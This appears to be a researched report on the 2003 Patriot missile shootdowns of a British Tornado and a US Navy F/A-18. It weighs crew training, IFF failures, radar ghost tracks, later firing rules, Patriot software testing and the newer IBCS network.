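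Central Command said within weeks that a Patriot had probably hit the jet, according to CBS News, but took more than 20 months to release a summary of its investigation. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the sequence of events given in the summary. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also mistook the jet for a missile and judged that the missile was aimed at the battery and the unit it was defending. Each report made the others seem more certain, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

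According to Riggs's sources, the second battery saw a symbol unlike any of the earlier false tracks. It showed that several batteries were following the object, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo's own position. The battalion's display confirmed this and showed another object, the other F/A-18, as unknown.

Seconds before the predicted impact, an officer in the battalion van ordered Echo to bring up its launchers. Hawley quotes the order as "Bring your launchers to ready" and writes that the tactical director meant only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The computer had a target in its queue and fired as soon as a launcher became available.

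An operator could have called up more data on the track, including its speed, which might have shown whether it was a missile or an aircraft. Iraqi missiles flew at up to three times the speed of sound, roughly four times as fast as a jet at 250 metres per second. Riggs reports that the Patriot missiles launched before anyone had looked. A few seconds later the display showed the target destroyed, and the crews celebrated what they took for a successful intercept.

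The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because an error in one could easily occur in the other or reach it through the network. Their radars had the same design, ran similar software and shared tracks through the same battalion computer. Data from a ship's radar or a control aircraft would have been a better check, but the Defense Science Board found that the links needed to combine such data were "simply not there".

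Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, came close to shooting down White's companion. The aircraft's label on the display had suddenly changed from unknown object to ballistic missile, and Alpha had orders to launch. Its officers had more time because they were further back, so they examined the flight data first and held their fire. The next day, Echo's display showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the battalion. The crew had authority to shoot but chose not to. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

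These two cases come closest to the comparison missing from the Patriot Vigilance study, because both crews received a false alarm and did not fire. Both belonged to the same battalion as the crew that fired. Alpha had time to check the flight data, and Echo had just learned from a fatal incident that its display could show false alarms. But the accounts come from unnamed people, and none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so there is little to check them against.

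### A misread aircraft or a missile that was never there

The accounts of the F/A-18 disagree about what lay behind the missile symbol, and about the order that led to the launch.

| Account | Behind the symbol | The battalion's order |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, on Central Command's summary | The F/A-18, mistaken for a missile | Launch two missiles |
| Riggs, from Army sources | The F/A-18, shown as a missile | Bring the launchers up |
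| Armed Forces Journal | The F/A-18, misclassified as a missile | Not described |
| Hawley, in 2017 | Nothing; interference created a false track | Bring the launchers to "ready" |

The accounts of the order may differ only in wording, since a short official summary could easily report the order's effect rather than its exact words. But if Central Command meant its summary literally, the battalion had decided to fire, and the confusion about modes did not matter. Riggs's sources and Hawley agree on the more detailed version, which makes it more likely, though both may draw on people from the same small community at Fort Bliss.

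The cause of the symbol is harder to establish. According to Hawley's 2017 account, electromagnetic interference with the radar produced a false ballistic missile track, and the system launched at it. The PAC-3's seeker then searched for the missile, found none and locked on to the F/A-18, which was "in the wrong place at the wrong time". Hawley had earlier written only that the system misclassified the aircraft.

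The false-track version explains how a slow jet could have been linked to the launch and impact points of a ballistic missile. It also explains why the crews celebrated, since they did not know an aircraft was involved. But a seeker examines only a small part of the sky, so the false missile would have had to lead the interceptor, by coincidence, to the patch that held an aircraft. The near miss at Alpha Battery makes this harder to believe, because a display there showed a real F/A-18 as a missile on the same night.

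Both explanations could be partly right. Interference, or confusion among several radars' reports, might have corrupted the track of a real aircraft until the computer classified it as a missile. That error could be called either a false track or a misclassified jet. No published evidence establishes that this happened, and the Defense Science Board was still receiving an additional assessment of the incident in March 2004, almost a year later.

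The crew's options depended on whether the symbol was a misread aircraft or no real object. A misread aircraft's speed or a valid IFF reply could have exposed the mistake. If nothing was there, an IFF query could not have produced a reply, and the displayed speed might have looked as convincing as the symbol. The crew's best evidence would then have been a friendly aircraft close to the interceptor's path. None of the four accounts records whether the battery queried the track or what reply it received.

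*Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reworded copy of an NBC report, says that the investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, but that the public summary gave no details. This claim about the crew's conduct is hard to assess without those details, because the violations might have been the failure to check the track, a fault in the order itself or something minor. The Washington Post reports that Central Command thought no discipline was warranted.

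Training had prepared Echo's crew and the battalion van to treat a ballistic missile track as urgent, accept confirmation from another battery and get launchers up in time. Those actions would have been correct against a real missile. The crews had no comparable practice with false tracks because the training equipment could not reproduce them. Peacetime drills also could not have taught the tactical director what "ready" would do under a procedure that commanders introduced during the war.

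## How far training explains the shootdowns

The inquiries all found that several failures had combined, but they differed widely on how much crew training mattered. The British board included it in one of eight contributory factors. The Army board was much harsher and criticised training by rote. US Central Command publicly blamed the Tornado's transponder for one loss and operator error for the other, and press reports of its two announcements don't mention training failures. The Defense Science Board included training in the last of three shortfalls.

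### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board first addressed Mode 4, the encrypted IFF query, which had worked badly in many training exercises as well as in the war. The board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. It wanted Mode 4 repaired and backed up with other protection, such as safe return corridors for aircraft. In remarks quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, suggested that the problem was neglected because the Pentagon did not consider IFF as important a purchase as large, visible weapons programmes.

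The board next found that Patriot, the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships were a long way from having a shared air picture, although people tended to assume that they routinely exchanged data and matched their tracks. A battery could be "very much alone", with its battalion headquarters as the closest contact, and in some cases even that link was weak.

The third shortfall was Patriot's operating philosophy and its procedures, displays and software. Largely automatic operation by crews who trusted the computer would suit a heavy missile attack, but it was a poor match for a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board proposed giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

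The summary therefore treats training as one part of a system designed for a different war. Hawley quotes an unclassified extract from the full report that makes the same connection, recommending better training to support a "man-in-the-loop protocol", in which a person takes part in engagement decisions. On this view, crews had learned to operate Patriot much as its designers intended, and retraining them without changing the system would have left much of the problem unsolved.

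The board may not have listed the three shortfalls in order of importance. The summary doesn't state that poor IFF did the most harm, and the full report is classified. The board's main task was to decide whether the programme for Patriot and its planned successor could absorb the lessons of the war, so it may have focused on equipment. It devoted most of a meeting in February 2004 to IFF. Only one briefing on its list has "training" in the title, and that one was about the move to the successor, though other briefings may well have covered training.

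### Whether another crew would have spared the Tornado

One way to test whether training was a cause is to ask if a more sceptical crew would have held fire on the same night, with everything else unchanged. That crew would have needed the authority and time to hold fire, and some reason to doubt the display.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold its fire. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence, and nothing in the British account suggests that they required it to. The crew also had about a minute to decide, by the Ministry of Defence's estimate. The computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, so the crew only had to wait and did not need to identify the track as a Tornado.

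The crew's main weakness was a lack of information. It got no reply to its Mode 4 query, and McCarthy argues that the voice relay to the battalion was too slow to check a supposed missile already on its way. Better training could not have supplied the missing data link, but it could have taught the crew that Mode 4 often failed, that Iraq was unlikely to have an aircraft nearby to launch such a missile, and that friendly jets descended towards Ali Al Salem. Those facts would have given the crew reason to doubt that the track was a missile, though they could not have proved it was friendly.

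A crew with good reasons for doubt might still have fired, because waiting would have put its own lives at risk if the doubts were wrong. People also misidentify targets when no computer is involved. According to CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Most of these decisions differed in kind from a Patriot crew's, so they can't be used to estimate a crew's error rate, but they are a reason not to assume that a more sceptical crew would have decided correctly.

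The British board also considered what other changes might have done. It expressed more confidence in some than in others:

| Change | What the British board expected | Would it have helped a crew with the same training? |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado answers in Mode 4 | No missile label and no engagement | Yes |
| The crew delays firing | Probable reclassification as an aircraft | The crew would have had to act against its training |
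| The battery has the wider air picture | A better chance of recognising a friendly aircraft | Probably, if the crew consulted it in time |
| The computer uses criteria based on Iraq's weapons | No stated probability | Yes, if the Tornado's descent no longer met them |
| Planners allow for the Patriot batteries | A different route might have resulted | Yes, if it avoided the battery or the suspicious descent |

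A working IFF is the surest of these changes, because it would have saved the aircraft even if the crew had trusted the computer completely. Training still matters. When any one of several changes could have prevented an accident, each missing safeguard is a cause, and blaming one does not reduce the blame on the others. A Mode 4 repair protects only aircraft whose equipment works, so a crew's judgment matters most when that equipment has failed.

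Narrower criteria might not have required new software. McCarthy writes that the battalion could have passed instructions over the voice relay, and the crew could have entered suitable limits by hand. The criteria are not public, so it is impossible to check whether limits suited to Iraq would have excluded this descent. If they would have, sending them to the crew before the flight could have done more to prevent the shootdown than months of training.

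Early reports partly blamed the Tornado's route. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the aircraft had reportedly failed to re-enter Kuwait through a zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The British board, which had the aircraft's data recorder, found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights. The board's summary mentions no missed zone.

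An earlier check of the Tornado's IFF might also have prevented its shootdown, without depending on the Patriot crew. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off. If the Tornado's equipment had already failed by then, the check would have alerted its crew, who could have used the procedures for returning without IFF. Those instructions were misleading, however, so this might not have been enough.

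### A harder test with the F/A-18

The second shootdown is weaker evidence that scepticism alone would have been enough. Authority was again not the obstacle, since Riggs reports that the battalion could launch without approval from above, and officers at Alpha Battery delayed firing at the other F/A-18 despite an order to launch.

Echo Battery and its battalion had much less time. An Army briefing slide on short-range Iraqi missiles lists the actual warning time as 30 to 45 seconds. That figure covers warnings to the forces under attack, so a crew may have had even less time to examine one track. The Patriots launched before anyone had checked the object's speed.

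A new drill might have helped more here than better judgment. Crews could be required to read out a track's speed before anyone raises the launchers, which takes only a few seconds and can be practised until it is automatic. A rule to confirm the firing mode before ordering the launchers to "ready" could also have prevented an accidental launch, whatever the director believed about the track. The problem with the existing drills was partly which steps they contained.

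A sceptical crew would have had less reason to doubt this display than the lone symbol in the Tornado case, because several batteries appeared to agree. Before the war, intelligence officers had told the battalion to expect heavy attacks with chemical warheads in the Karbala Gap, where White was flying. But Riggs's sources said that the displays clearly showed friendly aircraft in the region, and the battalion had been seeing false missiles for weeks. A crew that weighed all this carefully might still have fired, unless it also knew that the batteries could share the same error.

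It is uncertain whether a working IFF would have made a difference. The Los Angeles Times reasoned in April 2003 that three incidents made simple transponder faults an unlikely explanation. The British board later found such a fault in the Tornado, so the incidents need not have had a common cause. No published account establishes that White's transponder failed. A valid reply could have helped only if the symbol was a misread aircraft rather than a false track.

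Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have helped, because the computer had labelled this track a ballistic missile. A route well away from Echo would have helped under either explanation, since even an interceptor fired at a false track could not have locked on to an aircraft that wasn't nearby. UPI (2003) reports that avoiding Patriots was one of White's main concerns in his last email home, which also described the "airborne highways" that kept coalition aircraft apart. Pilots could avoid the batteries only as far as the routes of those highways and the planners' knowledge of the batteries' positions allowed.

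### False missiles from neighbouring radars

If the display itself was wrong, much of the responsibility moves from the crew to the radar and its software. *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, by the MIT professor Postol, gives a specific account of how the display could have been wrong. Postol had been a prominent critic of the Army's claims about Patriot in 1991.

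A radar measures distance by timing how long its pulse takes to return. Suppose that two similar radars, working in the same mode, illuminate one aircraft. The first may pick up an echo of the second radar's pulse and treat it as its own. If this echo arrives later than the true one, the computer places a second object farther away on the same line of sight:

extra distance = speed of light × delay / 2

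A delay of 0.1 milliseconds, the value in Postol's example, adds 15 kilometres to the aircraft's apparent distance. An aircraft 10 kilometres away and 5 kilometres up would then produce a "ghost" 25 kilometres away and 12.5 kilometres up. The ghost would also seem to move faster. If the aircraft crosses the line of sight at 250 metres per second and the delay stays constant, the ghost would seem to cross at 625 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound. Postol argues that, with suitable positions and movements, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent could match those of an Iraqi missile.

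Under this theory, the radars could be some distance apart. Postol assumes that they search no lower than three degrees above the horizon. Even with that limit, a radar facing the right direction could reach a jet at 30,000 feet from about 150 kilometres away. According to MIT Technology Review, the theory also holds that the system may have matched the ghosts to real aircraft nearby, which could explain why a battery fired at an aircraft when its display showed a missile.

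Some evidence fits the theory. The soldiers in Riggs's report said they had never seen such false tracks until they operated in Kuwait, where many batteries were close together. Hawley later wrote that electromagnetic interference had caused the false track before the F/A-18 was hit, but did not say that the interference came from another Patriot. Postol, however, had to estimate the batteries' positions and presented the theory as a guess. In White's case, the recorders whose data might have tested it were not working. The theory also does little to explain the Tornado shootdown, because the Tornado was a real aircraft whose descent met the computer's criteria.

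A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board's report had validated that the system performed as designed, and declined to comment further. Even if that is right, it does not address the mechanism Postol described, because every radar could work to its specification and still produce ghosts if the designers had not allowed for so many radars in one area. It would also do little to reassure the Army, since the board's complaint was that the design did not suit the war.

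If Postol is right, some checks that trainers might have taught would have failed. Reading out a target's speed, for example, would not necessarily have exposed a ghost, because a ghost can have a missile's speed. Crews would have needed to know the conditions that produced ghosts. An internal Army report quoted by Riggs concluded that the Army could have minimised the problem by sharing the experience of the battery in Jordan. Such a warning is much quicker to deliver than a new training programme, but without a technical explanation it might only have made crews suspicious.

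### The recommended reprimand

According to Hawley, an Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the person who was the battalion's tactical director on the night of the F/A-18 shootdown. The director had not stopped the engagement after the missiles were launched, and the board believed there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known.

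The short time available partly supports Hawley's objection. If the interception took place 20 kilometres away and the interceptor averaged one kilometre per second, the director had 20 seconds to notice a mistake, decide what to do and order an abort. Aborting would also have left Echo undefended if the missile was real. A fair test would be to show the same display to officers who did not know the outcome and count how many would abort.

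But the charge of hindsight bias is unproven, because Hawley does not say what evidence the Army board relied on. A speed reading that plainly belonged to a jet would have been good evidence at the time, much stronger than the presence of a friendly aircraft somewhere near the interceptor's path. Alpha's officers examined the other jet's flight data and found reason to hold fire, but they had more time and their track may have been different.

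The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with the Army's finding that crews had trained to too low a standard. Both can be right only if the evidence was so clear that even a poorly prepared officer should have acted on it. The Washington Post reported that Central Command decided against discipline, but that decision did not establish whether the director had made an avoidable mistake.

Hawley's broader defence is that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. This makes training a more important cause and reduces the blame on individuals. The defence best fits the crew that shot down the Tornado, because they followed the rules and had learned to fire early. It fits the tactical director less well, because forgetting the firing mode is a mistake rather than a trained response, though weak training and a confusing procedure could both make it more likely.

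### Commanders and the wider network

In 2003 Coyle told Government Executive that the problems came largely from systems that did not work well together and from the difficulty of combining data from many sensors. Two years later Coyle told SpaceNews that commanders should tell Patriot crews which aircraft were likely to fly over them. Coyle also thought that the operators trusted the computer too much and could take a larger part in decisions without slowing them much. A better network and better training would support each other, since a crew needs both a reason to question its display and another source to consult.

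McCarthy takes this approach furthest. The thesis examines seven levels of command in the Tornado case, from the aircrew and the battery to the combined headquarters in Qatar, and finds inadequate safeguards at every one. It lists poor training in identifying targets as a failure of the battalion, which let the crew work alone without preparing it to do so. The crew's trained trust in the computer appears only as part of the battery's working context. But the method assumes that an operator's error is a product of the surroundings, so it was always likely to find causes higher in the chain of command. It is good at finding missed safeguards, but it does not measure which mattered most.

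Some researchers doubt that any realistic training could make people reliable in this role. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air defence systems that supports new international law on autonomous weapons, Bode and Watts argue that operators are unintentionally "set up to fail". They say an operator needs to understand how the system selects targets, know the wider situation and be able to question the computer's decision. They consider strict training necessary for this but "not a panacea". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the wider picture for reasons that training could not have fixed.

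Hawley had reached a similar position by 2017. After years of pressing the Army for better training, Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and thought it often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. But Hawley also warned that such a system is in effect fully automatic when its crew is poorly trained. Training may therefore be necessary for meaningful human control but not enough to make that control reliable.

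### What two shootdowns can support

Hawley's 2007 report calls Patriot's friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent, or two of eleven engagements, unacceptable. The figure is correct, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the crews were because it also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at defended areas instead of nine, and crews had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been 2 per cent, although just as many airmen would have died.

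About one friendly sortie in 20,500 ended in a shootdown, which sounds much safer than the first figure, the share of decisions to fire that were wrong. A commander judging whether to trust a launch decision needs something like that share. A pilot would care more about the rate per sortie, preferably counting only flights within a battery's reach.

Both figures are very uncertain. If each engagement carried the same independent risk, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 18 per cent would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. A similar calculation for sorties gives roughly one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. Even these ranges are too precise, because the risk changed with the rules, the location and the state of each battery's communications.

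Neither rate isolates the effect of training, because there was no comparable group of better-trained crews in the same war. Suppose better training would have halved the expected number of shootdowns from two to one. If such incidents occur at random, the better-trained force would still have had about a 26 per cent chance of two or more shootdowns, and a force with unchanged training would have had about a 14 per cent chance of none.

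## Changes to firing rules, software and testing after 2003

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, a battery could then shoot only if the Air Force controller had specifically approved the engagement.

The Air Force had to restrict shots at missiles to protect jets that the computer mistook for missiles. A ban only on self-defence shots at anti-radiation missiles might have saved the Tornado, but not the F/A-18, which the crews saw as a ballistic missile. A rule requiring permission only for shots at aircraft would have saved neither jet, because neither appeared on the display as an aircraft.

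### What permission costs in seconds

The Air Force controller could see more of the airspace than any battery and could contact pilots, so a crew that asked for approval to fire reached someone who might know about a returning jet. But asking takes time, and crews have very little time to respond to a short-range missile.

Suppose a request passes from the battery to the battalion and on to the controller, and the answer returns the same way. If each of the four messages takes 10 seconds and the controller needs 15 seconds to decide, the crew waits 55 seconds. With 90 seconds' warning and an interceptor that needs 20 seconds to reach its target, the crew would have 15 seconds to spare. With 45 seconds' warning, the missile would land 10 seconds before the answer arrived.

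These message times are invented, but they show why Hawley thinks the rule effectively "took Patriot out of the fight". Patriot crews fired no more missiles in that war. Hawley adds that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot, so nobody found out what harm the rule would have done. If it had applied from the first day, a crew that had 90 seconds' warning of a missile heading for a camp of 4,000 soldiers would have needed to get permission in that time.

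### The rules in force now

Similar restrictions still applied in 2017, when Hawley wrote that the Air Force kept the authority for all Patriot shots. *Army ADA Faces the Future* (Laird and Timperlake, 2018), written after a visit to the Army's air defence school, describes looser rules that let crews respond rapidly to ballistic missiles but differ for aircraft and cruise missiles, which are slower.

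Both descriptions could be accurate if the holder of the authority delegates some of it in advance, which current doctrine allows. A U.S. Air Force advisory gives the power to identify and engage targets to the officer who runs air defence for the whole joint force, and recommends delegating it to the lowest practical level. Under the U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence, Army officers command the units, but joint directives and delegated authorities control their fire. None of these documents shows how much authority a Patriot crew has in a particular theatre.

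If crews do have more freedom against ballistic missiles, a friendly jet's safety still depends on how the computer classifies it. A jet misclassified as a ballistic missile, as the F/A-18 was, gets the fast procedure instead of the slower, more careful one for aircraft. Laird and Timperlake also want rules that allow a faster response to enemy aircraft and cruise missiles, which would leave less time to check even a correctly classified jet.

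The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) states that the Army has also stopped using automatic mode because of past friendly-fire incidents, although the system still has it. In semi-automatic mode, an order to bring launchers to "ready" can't fire a missile by itself, so the change prevents the kind of unintended launch that the tactical director probably caused in the F/A-18 case. It would have helped the Tornado less, since the Patriot crew in that case seems to have decided to fire.

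The Congressional Research Service doesn't say when the Army stopped using automatic mode. If it stopped before the twelve-day war between Iran and Israel, crews must have authorised by hand every Patriot shot among the Army's 125 engagements of ballistic missiles. That would be notable, because the usual argument for automatic mode is that people can't keep up with a mass attack. But it is hard to draw a lesson from the total without knowing how many missiles arrived together or which Army weapon engaged them.

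### Build 6 and the fire coordination centre

New firing rules changed who could approve a shot without giving that person better information. The Defense Science Board also wanted to change the system. In an unclassified extract that Hawley and Mares quote, it recommended that Patriot move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy, with "operator awareness and control of engagement processes". Hawley and Mares take this to mean that soldiers, not the computer, must make the final decision to fire, and that they need adequate information and the expertise to interpret it. An operator who approves whatever the computer recommends would not meet this standard, even in semi-automatic mode.

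The Army's main technical response was Post-Deployment Build 6, a software release for Patriot units already in service, with a wide range of fixes for problems that appeared in the war. The Army also used the software's trial to test a new way of making decisions, which Hawley describes in the 2007 report.

The proposed fire coordination centre was a larger team in the battalion's command post. The Army modelled it on the combat information centre of a Navy Aegis cruiser, where the crew combines data from the ship's sensors and radios and fights the air battle. If the idea worked, this team would replace the crews in the battery and battalion vans as the "trigger-puller". Hawley saw the proposal as an implicit admission that "two people inside a van" could no longer run engagements.

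The centre had to give its staff a better understanding of the air battle than the van crews had, and do so fast enough to be useful. Hawley puts the decision time in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds, which may be the origin of the later claim that the whole engagement took less than ten seconds. Even the British board's figure of one minute would be short for a larger team that has to share information and agree on what it means.

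The two shootdowns suggest limits to what the centre could have done. The battery that shot down the Tornado could reach its battalion only by a voice relay through another battery, so a better-informed battalion would have been of limited use until someone repaired that link. In the F/A-18 case, the battalion was already involved, and its display supported the error. Extra staff might have had time to check the track's speed, but they would have had data from the same radars.

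It isn't clear what became of the centre. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had added oversight to its engagement decisions, but did not mention the centre by name. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 description of a battery still includes an engagement control station with three operators, so the station has evidently survived. That doesn't rule out a larger team at the battalion.

### The 2006 user test

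The Army tried Build 6 in a four-part limited user test, in which soldiers rather than engineers operate the equipment. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the office that oversees the services' testing, described the test in two annual assessments, both titled *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. The 2006 assessment covers the schedule, and the 2007 assessment gives most of the results.

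| Part of the test | Date | Main published result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated air battles | August–September 2006; further runs in January–February 2007 | Met requirements against some ballistic missiles but not others; mixed results against aircraft and cruise missiles |
| Work with other forces' systems | September 2006 | Marked improvement since 2002, with some problems left |
| Live firings | October–November 2006 | Hit two ballistic missile targets and one cruise missile target |
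| Sustained operations in the field | November 2006 | Good reliability, but the unit was too slow to repair, set up and pack up its equipment |

Hawley's team evaluated how the soldiers performed. It had watched the test unit prepare from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. Neither Hawley nor DOT&E names the unit. The unit completed its scheduled training events, but its operators and crews did not reach the required level of performance.

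Hawley lists several reasons. The trainers focused on holding events rather than on what the soldiers could do afterwards. They spent too little time on the air battle, which was the main subject of the test. Their standards were too low, some of their methods were unsuitable, and the reviews after each exercise gave crews poor feedback. The team discussed many of the same faults in its 2006 report on training air defence crews.

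Simulated friendly-fire incidents were "still all-too-frequent" during the test, as were the conditions that lead to them. Hawley mentions dropped tracks, incorrectly matched tracks, and lost network connections.

Tracking errors and lost connections can each mislead a crew. When the radar loses an aircraft and finds it again, the system may treat it as a new object and drop its earlier identification. If the computer wrongly matches tracks from two batteries, it may show one aircraft as two or attach one object's label to another. A battery that loses its connection has only its own radar data, as in the Tornado case.

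These faults begin in the equipment, and poorly prepared crews are less likely to notice them. Incidents like those of 2003 returned despite the new software, probably because the system still produced misleading tracks and the crews who had to catch them had practised in much the same way as before. Hawley gives no counts, so it is unclear whether Build 6 made such incidents rarer.

### A "hollow test"

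When the crews' weaknesses became clear, the test planners restricted or scripted events so the crews could get through them. Hawley saw "a great deal" of this rescripting.

Removing failed events from a test raises the score without any improvement in the crew or the software. Suppose a test has 15 routine events and five ambiguous ones, and a crew handles all the routine events correctly but only one of the ambiguous ones. The crew scores 80 per cent. If the planners remove the four events that it failed, the score rises to 100 per cent. Those four events are also the ones most like the situations in which Patriot shot down friendly aircraft.

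Planners can have good reasons to simplify a test. Ranges, targets and soldiers' time are expensive, and if a crew is overwhelmed in the first hour, the rest of the software may go untested. Simplified tests can show whether a launcher fires or a data link connects, but not how people and software together would cope with a confusing track.

The crews' poor preparation would have spoiled the evidence even with the original script. Imagine that the following percentages are the shares of tracks that crews handle correctly:

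| Crew | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 80% | 95% |
| Poorly trained | 60% | 55% |

Here the new software helps a skilled crew but burdens an unskilled one. A test that used only poorly trained crews would suggest that the software made crews perform worse. This pattern is plausible for Build 6, because DOT&E found that it increased some operators' workload. If the testers had only the 55 per cent result, they couldn't tell whether the software or the training was responsible.

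The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, calls a test of this kind a "hollow test". In Hawley's summary, such a test satisfies the requirement to hold a test but adds nothing to what anyone knows about the system. More sophisticated statistics can't fix this, because the data never contained the necessary information. Hawley recommends checking, before the test starts, that the soldiers have reached the level of skill required for its events. An earlier review by Hawley and a colleague found that poor preparation was among the most common reasons why tests did not produce the answers they were meant to provide.

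The 2006 test produced some useful results. The live firings showed that the missiles could hit their targets, and the work with other forces' systems showed real progress. DOT&E also reported that some Patriot operations with Build 6 required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. But the test was a poor basis for judging the fire coordination centre, or whether the new software would prevent another shootdown.

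Hawley's team nevertheless came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release, which lets the Army issue equipment if it promises to fix the remaining problems later. According to Hawley, the request for the release mostly left out the problems with crew performance and training.

### Friendly aircraft in the tests

A test can also mislead if its airspace is too empty. DOT&E raised this concern in its 2005 assessment, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. The Army conducted five Patriot flight tests that year against a total of six targets, all ballistic missiles or stand-ins for them. Such tests are necessary, but they show little about how a battalion would treat hundreds of friendly jets.

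The office wanted evaluations of a whole battalion to use realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft". Simulators would feed these artificial targets into real Patriot equipment. The office also recommended testing Patriot during joint exercises with many kinds of aircraft, sensors and weapons.

A small test will probably miss a rare error. If Patriot misclassifies one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile, a test with 50 friendly flights has about a 5 per cent chance of revealing the problem. A test would need about 3,000 friendly flights to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

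Testers can find mistakes in fewer flights by choosing difficult ones. In the earlier example, one aircraft in 20 is silent and the computer mistakes one in 500 of those for a missile. With ordinary traffic, testers would need about 30,000 flights for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a mistake. If they simulated only silent aircraft, 1,500 would be enough. They could reduce the number further by making those aircraft descend towards a battery, as the Tornado did.

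The simulator in use in 2006 was badly suited to recreating the 2003 shootdowns. DOT&E recommended upgrading it to model IFF, which suggests that it could not yet simulate a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed, the central problem in the Tornado case. The Army had only one simulator for the test, so it could test only one battery at a time and couldn't recreate the F/A-18 shootdown, in which two batteries appeared to confirm each other's mistake.

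More than three years after a crew shot down a Tornado it had mistaken for an anti-radiation missile, the Army had also not yet carried out a required flight test against a realistic imitation of one. It had obtained a target through the Navy but lost it to a higher priority. The test was meant to show whether Patriot could defend itself against such a missile, not whether it could tell one from a jet.

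By 2007 the Army had bought a second simulator and planned to use both in 2009, with live friendly aircraft as well as simulated targets. But DOT&E still listed its advice on joint exercises and on modelling IFF as unresolved. In its report for 2020, DOT&E described a newer simulation of a Patriot battalion as too immature for operational testing. It was referring to ground tests of the national missile defence network, so the finding doesn't show how well the Army could simulate friendly traffic by then.

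### Repair plans for equipment but not for training

One reason the training problem lasted is that the programme manager had to write a repair plan only for faults in the equipment.

This was a matter of authority. The Army could refuse to release equipment until the manager had a plan, and the manager controlled the programme that would carry it out. But one Army command ran the schools, and another was responsible for training in many of the units. The Army's independent evaluator concluded that it couldn't order either command to act, and Hawley believed that only the Army's operations chief could.

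The Army's categories made matters worse because testers treated soldiers' performance as a support issue, like the supply of spare parts, and not as part of how well the system worked. A battery could therefore pass its test even if its crew often chose the wrong target.

DOT&E reported for 2014 that Patriot training was still inadequate for complex engagements, that no money was available to fix it and that management had accepted the risk. In its 2017 report, DOT&E repeated the finding for the next major software release, Build 8, and noted that tests of Builds 6, 6.5 and 7 had found the same weakness. The four successive tests spanned about eleven years.

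A formal repair plan might not have solved the training problem. In developmental testing before the 2006 user test, a Patriot battery averaged 7.8 hours between critical failures instead of the 21 it should have lasted, mainly because of its radar. The radar still fell short in 2014. The project office planned to replace it but couldn't afford to until after the next major test, and management accepted that risk too. But the radar had a planned replacement and an office responsible for it, while DOT&E mentions no equivalent for training.

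Hawley reported in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when crews faced something they had not practised. The public reports don't include the frequency of these incidents. DOT&E issued its full results for Build 8 in a classified report in April 2018.

### Sharing data from more sensors

The Army's largest change since then is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), a common command network that is replacing the separate control systems of Patriot and other air defence weapons. It is meant to let crews use data from many sensors instead of relying mainly on their own battery's radar. This addresses one of the Defense Science Board's main complaints, that a battery could be operating nearly alone.

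The Army is also buying a new radar whose three fixed faces let it watch all directions at once, unlike Patriot's older radar. According to DOT&E's report for 2025, it will feed a common picture of the air battle through IBCS. That would give a crew a better chance of tracking a friendly jet throughout its return flight, instead of first noticing it as it descends towards the battery.

Northrop Grumman, which makes IBCS, counts 32 successes in 32 flight tests since 2015, according to ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (2025). In an August 2025 test, IBCS and the new radar tracked and correctly classified a target that simulated an aircraft or cruise missile, and a Patriot missile destroyed it. A battalion carried out another flight test on 2 October 2025, which DVIDS's *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*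 describes as the culmination of an operational test.

Correct classification of a target is relevant to 2003, but a record of hits doesn't show how often the system would mistake a friend for an enemy. The operational tests of the new radar that the Army planned for 2026 may provide more evidence, but the assessment that follows them will be classified, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

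A shared picture can also spread an error, as may have happened between the batteries in the F/A-18 case. IBCS protects best when it combines sensors that fail in different ways and shows crews where each piece of information came from.

Cost will limit how quickly the Army can add such units. The Congressional Research Service estimates that equipping one four-battery Patriot battalion with IBCS and the new radar costs $1.792 billion. The Army has 15 active Patriot battalions and plans to add three between 2029 and 2031.

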